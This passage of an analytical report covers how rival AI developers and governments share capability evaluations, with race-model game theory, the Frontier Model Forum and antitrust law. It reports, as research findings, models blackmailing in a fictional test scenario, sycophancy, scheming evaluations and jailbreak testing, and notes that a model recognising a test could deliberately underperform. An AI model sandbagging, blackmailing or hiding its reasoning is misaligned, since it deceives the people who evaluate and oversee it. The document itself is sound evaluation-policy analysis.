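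Evidence of ability is less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, but it can't pretend to succeed at something it is unable to do. The Astra models' successes would still show ability even if the models knew that Zero Energy was a simulation, whereas a failure might reflect inability, weak elicitation or a decision not to try. A testing body can therefore show much more convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

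## When knowing a rival's capabilities increases danger

Rival developers may act less safely when they learn what each other's AI systems can do, although the case for revealing capabilities assumes that this knowledge makes people act more safely. A company that learns a competitor is only weeks behind may skip a round of safety tests to stay ahead, and the competitor may skip one to catch up. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, mostly in models where rivals race to build a powerful technology and a careless winner causes a disaster that harms everyone.

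### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
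3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, matters because a team can gain at most one point by cutting corners. Cutting corners rarely changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10, but it nearly always can if they range only up to 0.5.

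Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. With two teams, their results are as follows, and safety stops at 1 wherever a formula gives more:

- If nobody knows any capability, including their own, both teams choose *s* = *µ*/2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take more risks.
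- If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead.

Suppose *e* is 0.8, *µ* is 1 and the leader has a capability of 0.9. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 regardless of its rival's capability, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams now learn both capabilities, and the rival's is only 0.1, the leader can choose complete safety, which gives it a score of −0.1. To beat that, the rival would have to cut its safety below 0.2, so its AI would succeed less than 20% of the time and its expected payoff would be less than 0.2. It gets 0.2 by letting the leader win safely, so it has no reason to race, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

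If the rival's capability is 0.82 and the leader chooses complete safety, the rival could overtake it with any safety level below 0.92, raising its own expected payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.92. The leader therefore cuts its precautions, the rival cuts its own in response, and they stop only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.08/0.8 = 0.1. The rival would then have to go below 0.02 to win, which would give it no higher an expected payoff than letting the leader win. Both teams have given up nearly all caution, and the chance of disaster has risen from 50% to 90%.

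Whether openness helps on average depends on how often each situation comes up. With *e* still at 0.8, the formulas give these chances of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be:

| What the teams know | *µ* = 1 | *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% |

The danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If each team already knows its own, making capabilities public reduces the danger slightly when *µ* is 1 and increases it when *µ* is 2. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. Raising *µ* from 2 to 4 makes it about four times rarer for both teams to be that weak, and the chance of disaster falls from 27% to 7%. When capabilities are public, the danger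 comes from near-ties, which become only about half as common, so the chance of disaster falls from 35% to 19%.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams and *µ* at 2, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know no one's capability, including their own, and about 60% whether they know only their own or everyone's.

### Luck, and losers who also build

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead can justify a huge risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is the difference in score and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2, 73% if it is 10, and 99% if it is 50.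 As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, where the highest score always wins.

States are still at least as safe knowing no one's capabilities as knowing only their own. But whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge now depends on how much luck affects the race. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, with an enmity of 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous only when *m* exceeded about 6, the level at which a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In a less decisive race, a state that discovers a near-tie has little reason to cut its precautions because doing so barely improves its chances, and public knowledge still discourages weak states from gambling.

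Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while a technology is new and nobody knows what will work, and high as development nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had converged, and the United States was spending far more to speed up its work. This suggests that openness about capabilities is safest early on. A shared evaluation body that followed this advice would have to judge which stage AI had reached, and nobody has a reliable way to measure decisiveness. When Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote their paper, they could still cite experts who thought transformative AI was decades away.

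They also consider a race in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The danger then rises whatever the states know, because each state benefits less from its own caution. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, since developers that come second still release their models.

Their historical examples include the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a small lead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate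 their theory, so the cases don't test it. Khrushchev's boast does show that an unverified claim can frighten a rival without giving it an accurate picture of what it faces.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Both of these models involve a single decision, but developers watch each other for years and can respond to what they see. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as at least one firm keeps going, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

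If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race never goes beyond the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. A firm can stop there without fear of falling behind, because its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If the rival learns of it only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. With a long enough delay, the firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Once detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though they go past the limit by an amount that gets smaller as the delay gets shorter.

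Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be irrational and never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may both stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever is low, and doubling the odds that a rival is rational cuts the upper limit on that probability to a quarter of what it was.

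Transparency can do harm when trust is limited. If a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by racing on until it has proof. When both firms reason this way, neither stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8%. If the unit of time is a year, the firms can both stop at once when detecting a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average. When detection takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it takes less than 0.6 years, a firm benefits from stopping first because its rival will soon find out. The example assumes extreme distrust and a technology with a 63% chance of causing disaster in each year of racing. It proves that a partial improvement in transparency can backfire, but gives little idea of how likely this is among AI developers.

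In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again. The firms might keep pace with safety research instead of racing ahead of it, but each can build a hidden lead with unreleased models. If the risk from racing is low, they race however open they are. If the risk is high, they can keep to a safe pace however long it takes them to see each other's models. At intermediate levels of risk, they can do so only if that delay is short enough. Knowing a rival's capabilities plays a different role here because it lets each firm check that the other is holding back. Armstrong and colleagues accept in a footnote that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

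### Christiano's case for openness

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in 2023 that sharing information about language models' capabilities significantly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment in AI. He encouraged the evaluation group now called METR to publish more, including its test tasks, its results for particular systems, and even small improvements in the design of agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks.

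Christiano's main premise is that people handle AI badly when they underestimate it. A developer that thinks its model is harmless won't pay to protect it from thieves. A careful developer may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and governments mostly react to dangers they can see. He thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. The UK institute's mistaken forecast about its Zero Energy test supports his worry about underestimation. The idea that governments act on what they learn has less support, since CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the American export controls.

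Christiano also believed that publication would speed up AI development only a little. He argued that the people who push hardest for progress already know what models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. He added that faster progress now uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. For agents, he guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would slow later progress by half a day. He also thought a day would be worth about twice as much later, when researchers could study more dangerous systems and governments would be attentive. On these figures the two effects cancel out. But if later progress slowed by only a tenth of a day, the later time would have to be ten times as valuable to make up for the lost day. Christiano accepted a range from zero to 0.9 days, and acknowledged that others expect early momentum to speed up later progress too. The argument is weaker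 now than in 2023, because it relied on developers investing too little in agents.

A further premise was that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they work through steps that people can read and check. Critics replied that developers would soon train agents on whole tasks by rewarding success, and that the agents' real reasoning might then stop appearing in those steps. Developers have since widely adopted this kind of training, which favours the critics. However, Christiano's case doesn't depend on this premise, because people who think better agents are dangerous could still accept that the benefits of understanding AI outweigh the drawbacks.

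He estimated that these benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster development, but called this a wild guess. Other objections concerned evaluators' methods. Testing a design that thousands of users are about to try anyway adds little danger, but building a more capable agent than anyone else would have built might add more. Developers could also compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities.

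### Information about rivals and information about hazards

Christiano reaches a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues largely because they consider different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team already knows exactly how likely its choices are to cause a disaster and can only learn how capable the teams are. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit Christiano expects, which is that people will stop underestimating the danger. His estimate of the downsides, in turn, includes faster progress in general but not the possibility that two close rivals will cut corners in response to each other.

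These two kinds of information can have opposite effects. In the earlier example, two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.82 faced a 90% chance of disaster once they knew how close they were. Suppose they also learn that a disaster would be far worse than they thought, worth −9 instead of 0. If the leader chooses complete safety, the rival can still overtake it with a safety just below 0.92. But the rival would then face an 8% chance of losing 9, so its expected payoff would be 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore choose complete safety without giving the rival a reason to overtake it, and the chance of disaster falls to zero although the teams are as close as before. If a disaster were worth only −1, the chance would fall only from 90% to 80%.

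In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern for two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be severe enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they think it would be less severe and they are nearly level, both race. States also race more readily when they are certain that superintelligence is possible, so a test that proves rapid progress could encourage a race even if the developer weren't identified.

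In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lower risk makes racing more likely, so an evaluator who reports that a technology is safer than people feared may weaken developers' reasons to hold back. This doesn't justify hiding the finding, but it does make a mistaken report that a technology is safe more harmful.

Most test results contain both kinds of information. When the UK institute published its Zero Energy results, it warned organisations about what attackers might soon be able to do and showed OpenAI's rivals how much OpenAI's models had improved. One response to Christiano's argument was to suggest publishing only the best score on each task across all the models tested. The evaluators replied that they already reported only how many agents had completed each task, which also makes companies harder to compare. Such methods work less well when everyone can guess which developer has the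 best model, and they make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

### How far the models fit real developers

The safest case in these models, where nobody knows even their own capabilities, isn't realistic, because developers test their own AI systems and can buy access to their rivals' released ones. In practice, a shared body can influence only what developers know about unreleased systems, and it can't give them the exact numbers used in the models. If testers fail to elicit a system's full capabilities, a near-tie may look like a wide gap, or the reverse.

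Developers also release new models every few months, and the company in second place still has customers. This suggests that coming first matters less than it would in a race with a single finish line, which makes openness safer. But developers who expect AI to automate AI research may believe that a small lead will soon become permanent, and that belief would be enough to make them cut corners.

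Many of the models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race between the United States and China but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part. It treats the pace of safety research as fixed, although real developers choose how much to spend on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out the choice of what to disclose, although developers can hide or exaggerate their results and voluntary disclosure is often incomplete.

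People may also behave differently from the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. People chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. Their odds of choosing one were about 1.8 times higher if the opponent had just done so, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks. These results cast doubt on the idea that a weak competitor will give up once it knows it is losing, and that information about hazards will make people careful. But the findings about opponents and falling behind come from exploratory analyses, and unsafe moves endangered only the player who made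 them, so nobody could cause a disaster for both.

These models leave out governments, customers and the public, which is their most important omission for a shared body. Only the competitors receive information, so nobody can use a finding to delay a release or protect a computer network. The models can therefore show that it is dangerous to inform a close rival, but not that it is dangerous to inform anyone else.

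### What to report and to whom

A shared body has little reason to keep results for released models secret, except for details that would help an attacker. Rivals can test these models themselves, and without published results the public and most governments would learn much less. Results for unreleased models need more care, because a precise score could reveal to developers that they are nearly tied.

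In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers report early signs of a dangerous capability to government AI institutes, not to the public, as soon as internal tests find them. The institutes would protect this information more strictly as a model came closer to an agreed red line, and would pass it to institutes abroad that could keep it equally secure. A government would then learn about the hazard without telling close rivals how they compare. But other developers need a warning if their own models might have the same ability. The institute could tell them what the ability is, how to test for it and which safeguards failed, without naming the developer that reported it or giving that developer's score.

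When developers have promised to slow down, each needs to know whether the others are doing so. A shared body should then report on unreleased models to all of them, because each fears that another has a hidden lead. It should also report quickly, since Fudenberg and Koh's example of distrustful firms suggests that a modest improvement in speed may only encourage each developer to wait for the others to stop first.

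## Exchanging findings and tests between rivals

Competing AI developers already exchange some safety information, like for like. They can trade warnings, test methods and access to their models, and they give up something different with each.

Rival AI developers can exchange warnings, test methods and access to their models. A warning describes a threat or a flaw, such as signs that hackers are trying to steal a model or a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A developer loses little by sharing a warning once it has fixed its own flaw, and rivals often need it because a trick that works on one model may work on others. Test methods include questions, grading rules and the software that lets a model use tools. Sharing them saves a rival months of work, but the rival could then train its model on the questions. Access lets a rival's staff query the model themselves, perhaps with some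 safeguards off. They may find flaws that its owner missed, but they also learn what the model can do and could use its answers to improve their own model.

A developer that publishes a finding gives it to everyone, including criminals and companies that never contribute anything, and cannot attach conditions. In an exchange, the developer chooses who receives the finding, limits what they may do with it and expects something back. Exchange suits material that publication would ruin or make dangerous, such as secret test questions or a working method for defeating safeguards, but it prevents anyone outside the group from using or checking the material.

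Exchange also differs from reporting to a regulator, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, explains in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, while an incident report goes from a company to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum argues that taking part in sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then limit what they share. This is plausible, since a company's lawyers will hesitate to approve a candid account that could reach a regulator, but it also suits the Forum's members. If the Forum is right, a shared body's two purposes, helping rivals exchange findings and informing governments, conflict directly.

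### When sharing pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, each make one safety finding per three-month round. When one shares a finding, the receiver gains 10 and the giver loses 4 through staff time, reduced advantage and legal risk.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −4, B gets 10 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 10, B gets −4 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 4 if it withholds, and the same is true of B. If they deal with each other only once, both withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 6 if both had shared.

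The developers can do better if they expect to meet again. Let *δ* be the weight each gives to the next round compared with the present one. It falls if a developer is impatient or thinks the relationship may end. If each developer shares until the other withholds, and never shares after that, then sharing for ever is worth 6 + 6*δ* + 6*δ*² + … = 6/(1 − *δ*), while withholding brings 10 now and nothing later. Sharing is at least as good when 6/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 10, that is, when *δ* ≥ 0.4. In general, the threshold is the giver's cost divided by the receiver's benefit.

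A weight of 0.4 on the next round is low for companies that expect to compete for years. A developer that cared about the future as much as the present would keep sharing even if it thought each round had a 60% chance of being the last. But a developer that expects AI to automate AI research may think the race will end soon, and so give the next round little weight. If both developers know exactly which round will be the last, neither will share in any round. Neither shares in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by withholding in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

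### What a shared body can add

The calculation assumes that each developer sees at once when the other withholds. In practice, withholding can be hard to detect, because a developer that reports nothing may have found nothing. If A notices a breach with probability *p*, the threshold becomes 4/(4 + 6*p*), which is 0.57 if A notices half of all breaches and 0.87 if A notices one in ten. A shared body could detect more breaches by comparing members' reports with what its own testers find in the same models.

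The body could also remove the temptation to withhold by collecting both findings and releasing them only when both have arrived. A developer that sends nothing would then get 0 instead of 10, while one that shares would get 6, so sharing is the better choice even if the two never deal with each other again. The body must be able to recognise a worthless finding before it releases the other one, so it needs technically skilled staff, and its members must let those staff read everything.

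Confidentiality reduces the giver's loss from sharing a finding. If the body removes the giver's name and restricts how recipients may use the finding, and this cuts the loss from 4 to 2, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

These measures cannot make an exchange work when one side has too little to offer. Suppose each side loses 4 by sharing its findings in a round, and the leader's findings are worth 10 to a weaker rival, but the rival's are worth only 3 to the leader. The leader would lose 1 in every round, so it refuses however much it values future rounds, although the two together would gain 5 per round. Even if the rival's findings were worth 5 to the leader, it would share only if it valued the next round at least 0.8 times as much as the current one.

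A larger group can leave the leader better off. If the leader still loses 4 by sharing one report, and three weaker members each send back a finding worth 3, its net gain is 5. The loss may grow as more rivals read the report, however, so this works best for warnings, which give away little commercial advantage. The leader may also have a selfish reason to warn a rival that has nothing to offer, because a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation or lost customers for all of them. If a safer rival is worth more than 4 to the leader, it will share even if it gets nothing back.

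### The reciprocity rule

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute information receive it from others. The rule gives developers a reason to join and prevents non-contributors from benefiting. It also replaces each developer's private threat to stop sharing with a condition that the whole group applies.

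The proposal combines exchange among developers with reports to governments, and it sorts the information by who may see it:

| Information | Government | Contributing developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, hardware, methods and planned training runs | Yes | No |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, monitoring and security practices | Yes | Yes |

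The experts, from universities and civil society, advise the other participants in return for what they receive. Governments don't have to contribute findings.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more capable. In their biology example, only governments would see the list of biological data used in training, but rivals would also learn which dangerous papers a developer chose to leave out. Rivals would see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities too, which could reveal that developers are nearly tied. Removing the developer's name might help, though Kolt and colleagues warn that readers could sometimes guess it from the tests.

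A more practical weakness is that the rule sets no minimum for how much a developer must contribute or how useful it must be, so a member could send trivial reports and collect valuable ones. The proposal includes a kind of bond, which developers pay before they join and get back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. In the game above, a penalty of 4 for each breach would cancel the gain from withholding, or 8 if the body caught only half of the breaches. Somebody would still have to judge good faith, which is as hard as noticing a breach.

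Strict reciprocity can also reduce safety. A small developer with nothing to contribute would receive no warnings, even if its model had the same flaw that the others had found and fixed.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the main standing arrangement for exchange between rival developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, to join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Each member has a seat on the board. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of the American testing centre's allocation.

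The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from its four founders and several philanthropies. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients and then, in November 2025, more than $5.2 million to another 11. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test. When rivals pay for a new test together, no company has to share its own test first and hope for something in return.

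In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. It covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) and ways to corrupt its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is responsible, how they operate and what traces they leave.
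- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also allows members to use what they receive only to improve their safeguards, design safety tests, repair their own systems or create training data that closes a known safety gap. These limits cannot stop a member from inferring how far a rival has progressed.

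In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said members had shared information in these categories, including collections of jailbreaks. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May, it said the first year had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

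Outsiders cannot check much of this. Neither account gives the number of reports, a dated example or a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning. Outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute or one or two supply nearly everything. They also can't tell whether any member has reported a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, which would probably be both the most useful kind of report and the one most likely to harm the member that shared it. Sharing a list of well-known jailbreaks does a member almost no harm, so it is weak evidence that members would share more damaging information. The Forum has good reason to keep the details of a flaw secret, but it could publish yearly totals for each category without helping an attacker.

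In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation is training a new model on an existing model's answers, which can reproduce much of the original's ability at far lower cost. The companies' terms of service forbid competitors to do this. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

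Rivals should find this exchange easy. A description of suspicious accounts reveals little about the sharing company's own models, and all three companies lose customers to the copies. US officials estimated the lost profit at billions of dollars a year, so the companies had a strong commercial motive to share. They also have a safety argument, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether they would share information that helped one of them at another's expense.

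### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Companies take a bigger risk when they give rivals access to their models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. The testers used the ordinary developer interface, but each company relaxed some of its models' filters that would have blocked the tests.

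Anthropic mostly looked for harmful behaviour. In its largest test, a version of Claude that answers any request played users in invented situations, and Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and sometimes encouraged users who seemed to have delusions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this especially often, while o3 was the least sycophantic overall. In a fictional scenario where a model had a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

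OpenAI tested whether the Claude models obeyed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or deceived people:

| OpenAI's test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini scored higher than the Claude models |
| Answering factual questions without internet search | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors |
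| Scheming in 13 simulated situations, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

These figures are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. When OpenAI's staff read the answers in one of the jailbreak tests, they found that most of the gap between the reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader. OpenAI had also designed nearly all the scheming situations to catch its own smaller models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to change the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates can't be compared with other models' rates.

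Rivals know how to test, but they don't know each other's models well enough to elicit their best performance. Anthropic and OpenAI also lacked some of the access they needed when they tested each other's models. Anthropic could not run tests that required reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted it in its report.

Both companies still benefited from the exercise. Anthropic learned about weaknesses in Claude and improved its own tools. OpenAI found that Anthropic's criticisms mostly matched problems it was already working on, but it valued the unfamiliar scenarios. The public also learned from the findings, which both companies published, but part of the information was already dated because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out.

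Anthropic, one of the two participants, did not expect such tests to become a large part of its safety work. The tests took a lot of organising and required experience with unfamiliar models, and Bowman and colleagues thought that publishing test materials would often help more developers with less effort.

The exercise also showed that giving a rival access carries risks. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, still hoped joint testing would become a "regular practice", and both companies planned to expand it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

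In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had almost agreed on a successor before that summer's security incidents at OpenAI. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a legally binding pact that would give each company access to the other's commercial models and forbid it to keep the data. Rai wrote that talks were continuing, but two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and then collapsed. The pact would have covered only models that were already on sale.

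Independent evaluators get more access than rivals do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given some of them early versions of unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the models' private reasoning. In return, they sign confidentiality agreements and let OpenAI review what they publish. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for still deeper access with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator with no competing model to improve is a much smaller commercial threat than a rival. A shared body with its own testers could therefore let rivals exchange test results without giving them access to each other's models.

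### What competition law allows

Competitors can use shared information to compete less. Two petrol stations that tell each other next week's prices may both raise them without agreeing to do so. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but it becomes more suspect when the information is recent, detailed and useful for predicting what a rival will charge, make or release.

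Cybersecurity offers the closest precedent. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it, without raising concerns. They distinguished this from sharing information about prices, costs, customers or business plans. The legal analysis *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, published on Mondaq, concludes that warnings about AI vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents can resemble this kind of technical sharing. Discussions of model capabilities, release dates, investment in training and the pace of development carry more legal risk, as do discussions of common technical standards, which could shut out a competitor that cannot afford to meet them.

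An agreement that restricts competition may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The Court rejected the society's defence that cheap engineering would endanger the public. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. AI developers would have a stronger defence if they argued that an exchange helps each of them make a better product.

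The developers had little official guidance when these questions became urgent. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow the development of frontier models until safety research caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

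AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called the request "moat-digging" and suspected that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit claimed that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

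Other officials were sceptical of an exemption but open to cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited the companies to bring their concerns to him, and the department was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also rejected an exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

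In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026) go further, calling the request for an exemption a ruse. The competition lawyer Evan Miller doesn't go that far, but argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The critics and the officials disagree more about the companies' motives than about the law. The view that rivals may exchange safety information has broad support, but there is much more doubt about whether they may agree to slow down.

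Guidance would tell the companies what the federal agencies intend to do, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue, and courts would not have to follow it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some further protection. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a project face ordinary rather than triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this protection incomplete for agreements to slow development.

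A shared evaluation body takes the least legal risk when it passes on warnings and the most when it tells rivals about each other's unreleased models. In the race models, sharing that information can also be dangerous. A joint slowdown is harder to handle because members would need some of that information to check on one another. The body's own staff could inspect the models and tell members only whether each company had stayed within the limit, not its scores or release dates. That would make the exchange of information safer, but the agreement to slow down could still be illegal. Developers that want to slow down together would be much safer with a new law that permits it.

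## Governments testing models together

The government institutes in the International Network have tested AI models jointly three times. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes don't sell models, so they lose little by sharing what they find, and they published reports on all three exercises. Publication suggests that the purpose was revelation, but the reports contain much more about how to test a model than about what any particular model can do. This makes the Network hard to classify under the distinction between revelation and exchange.

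| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
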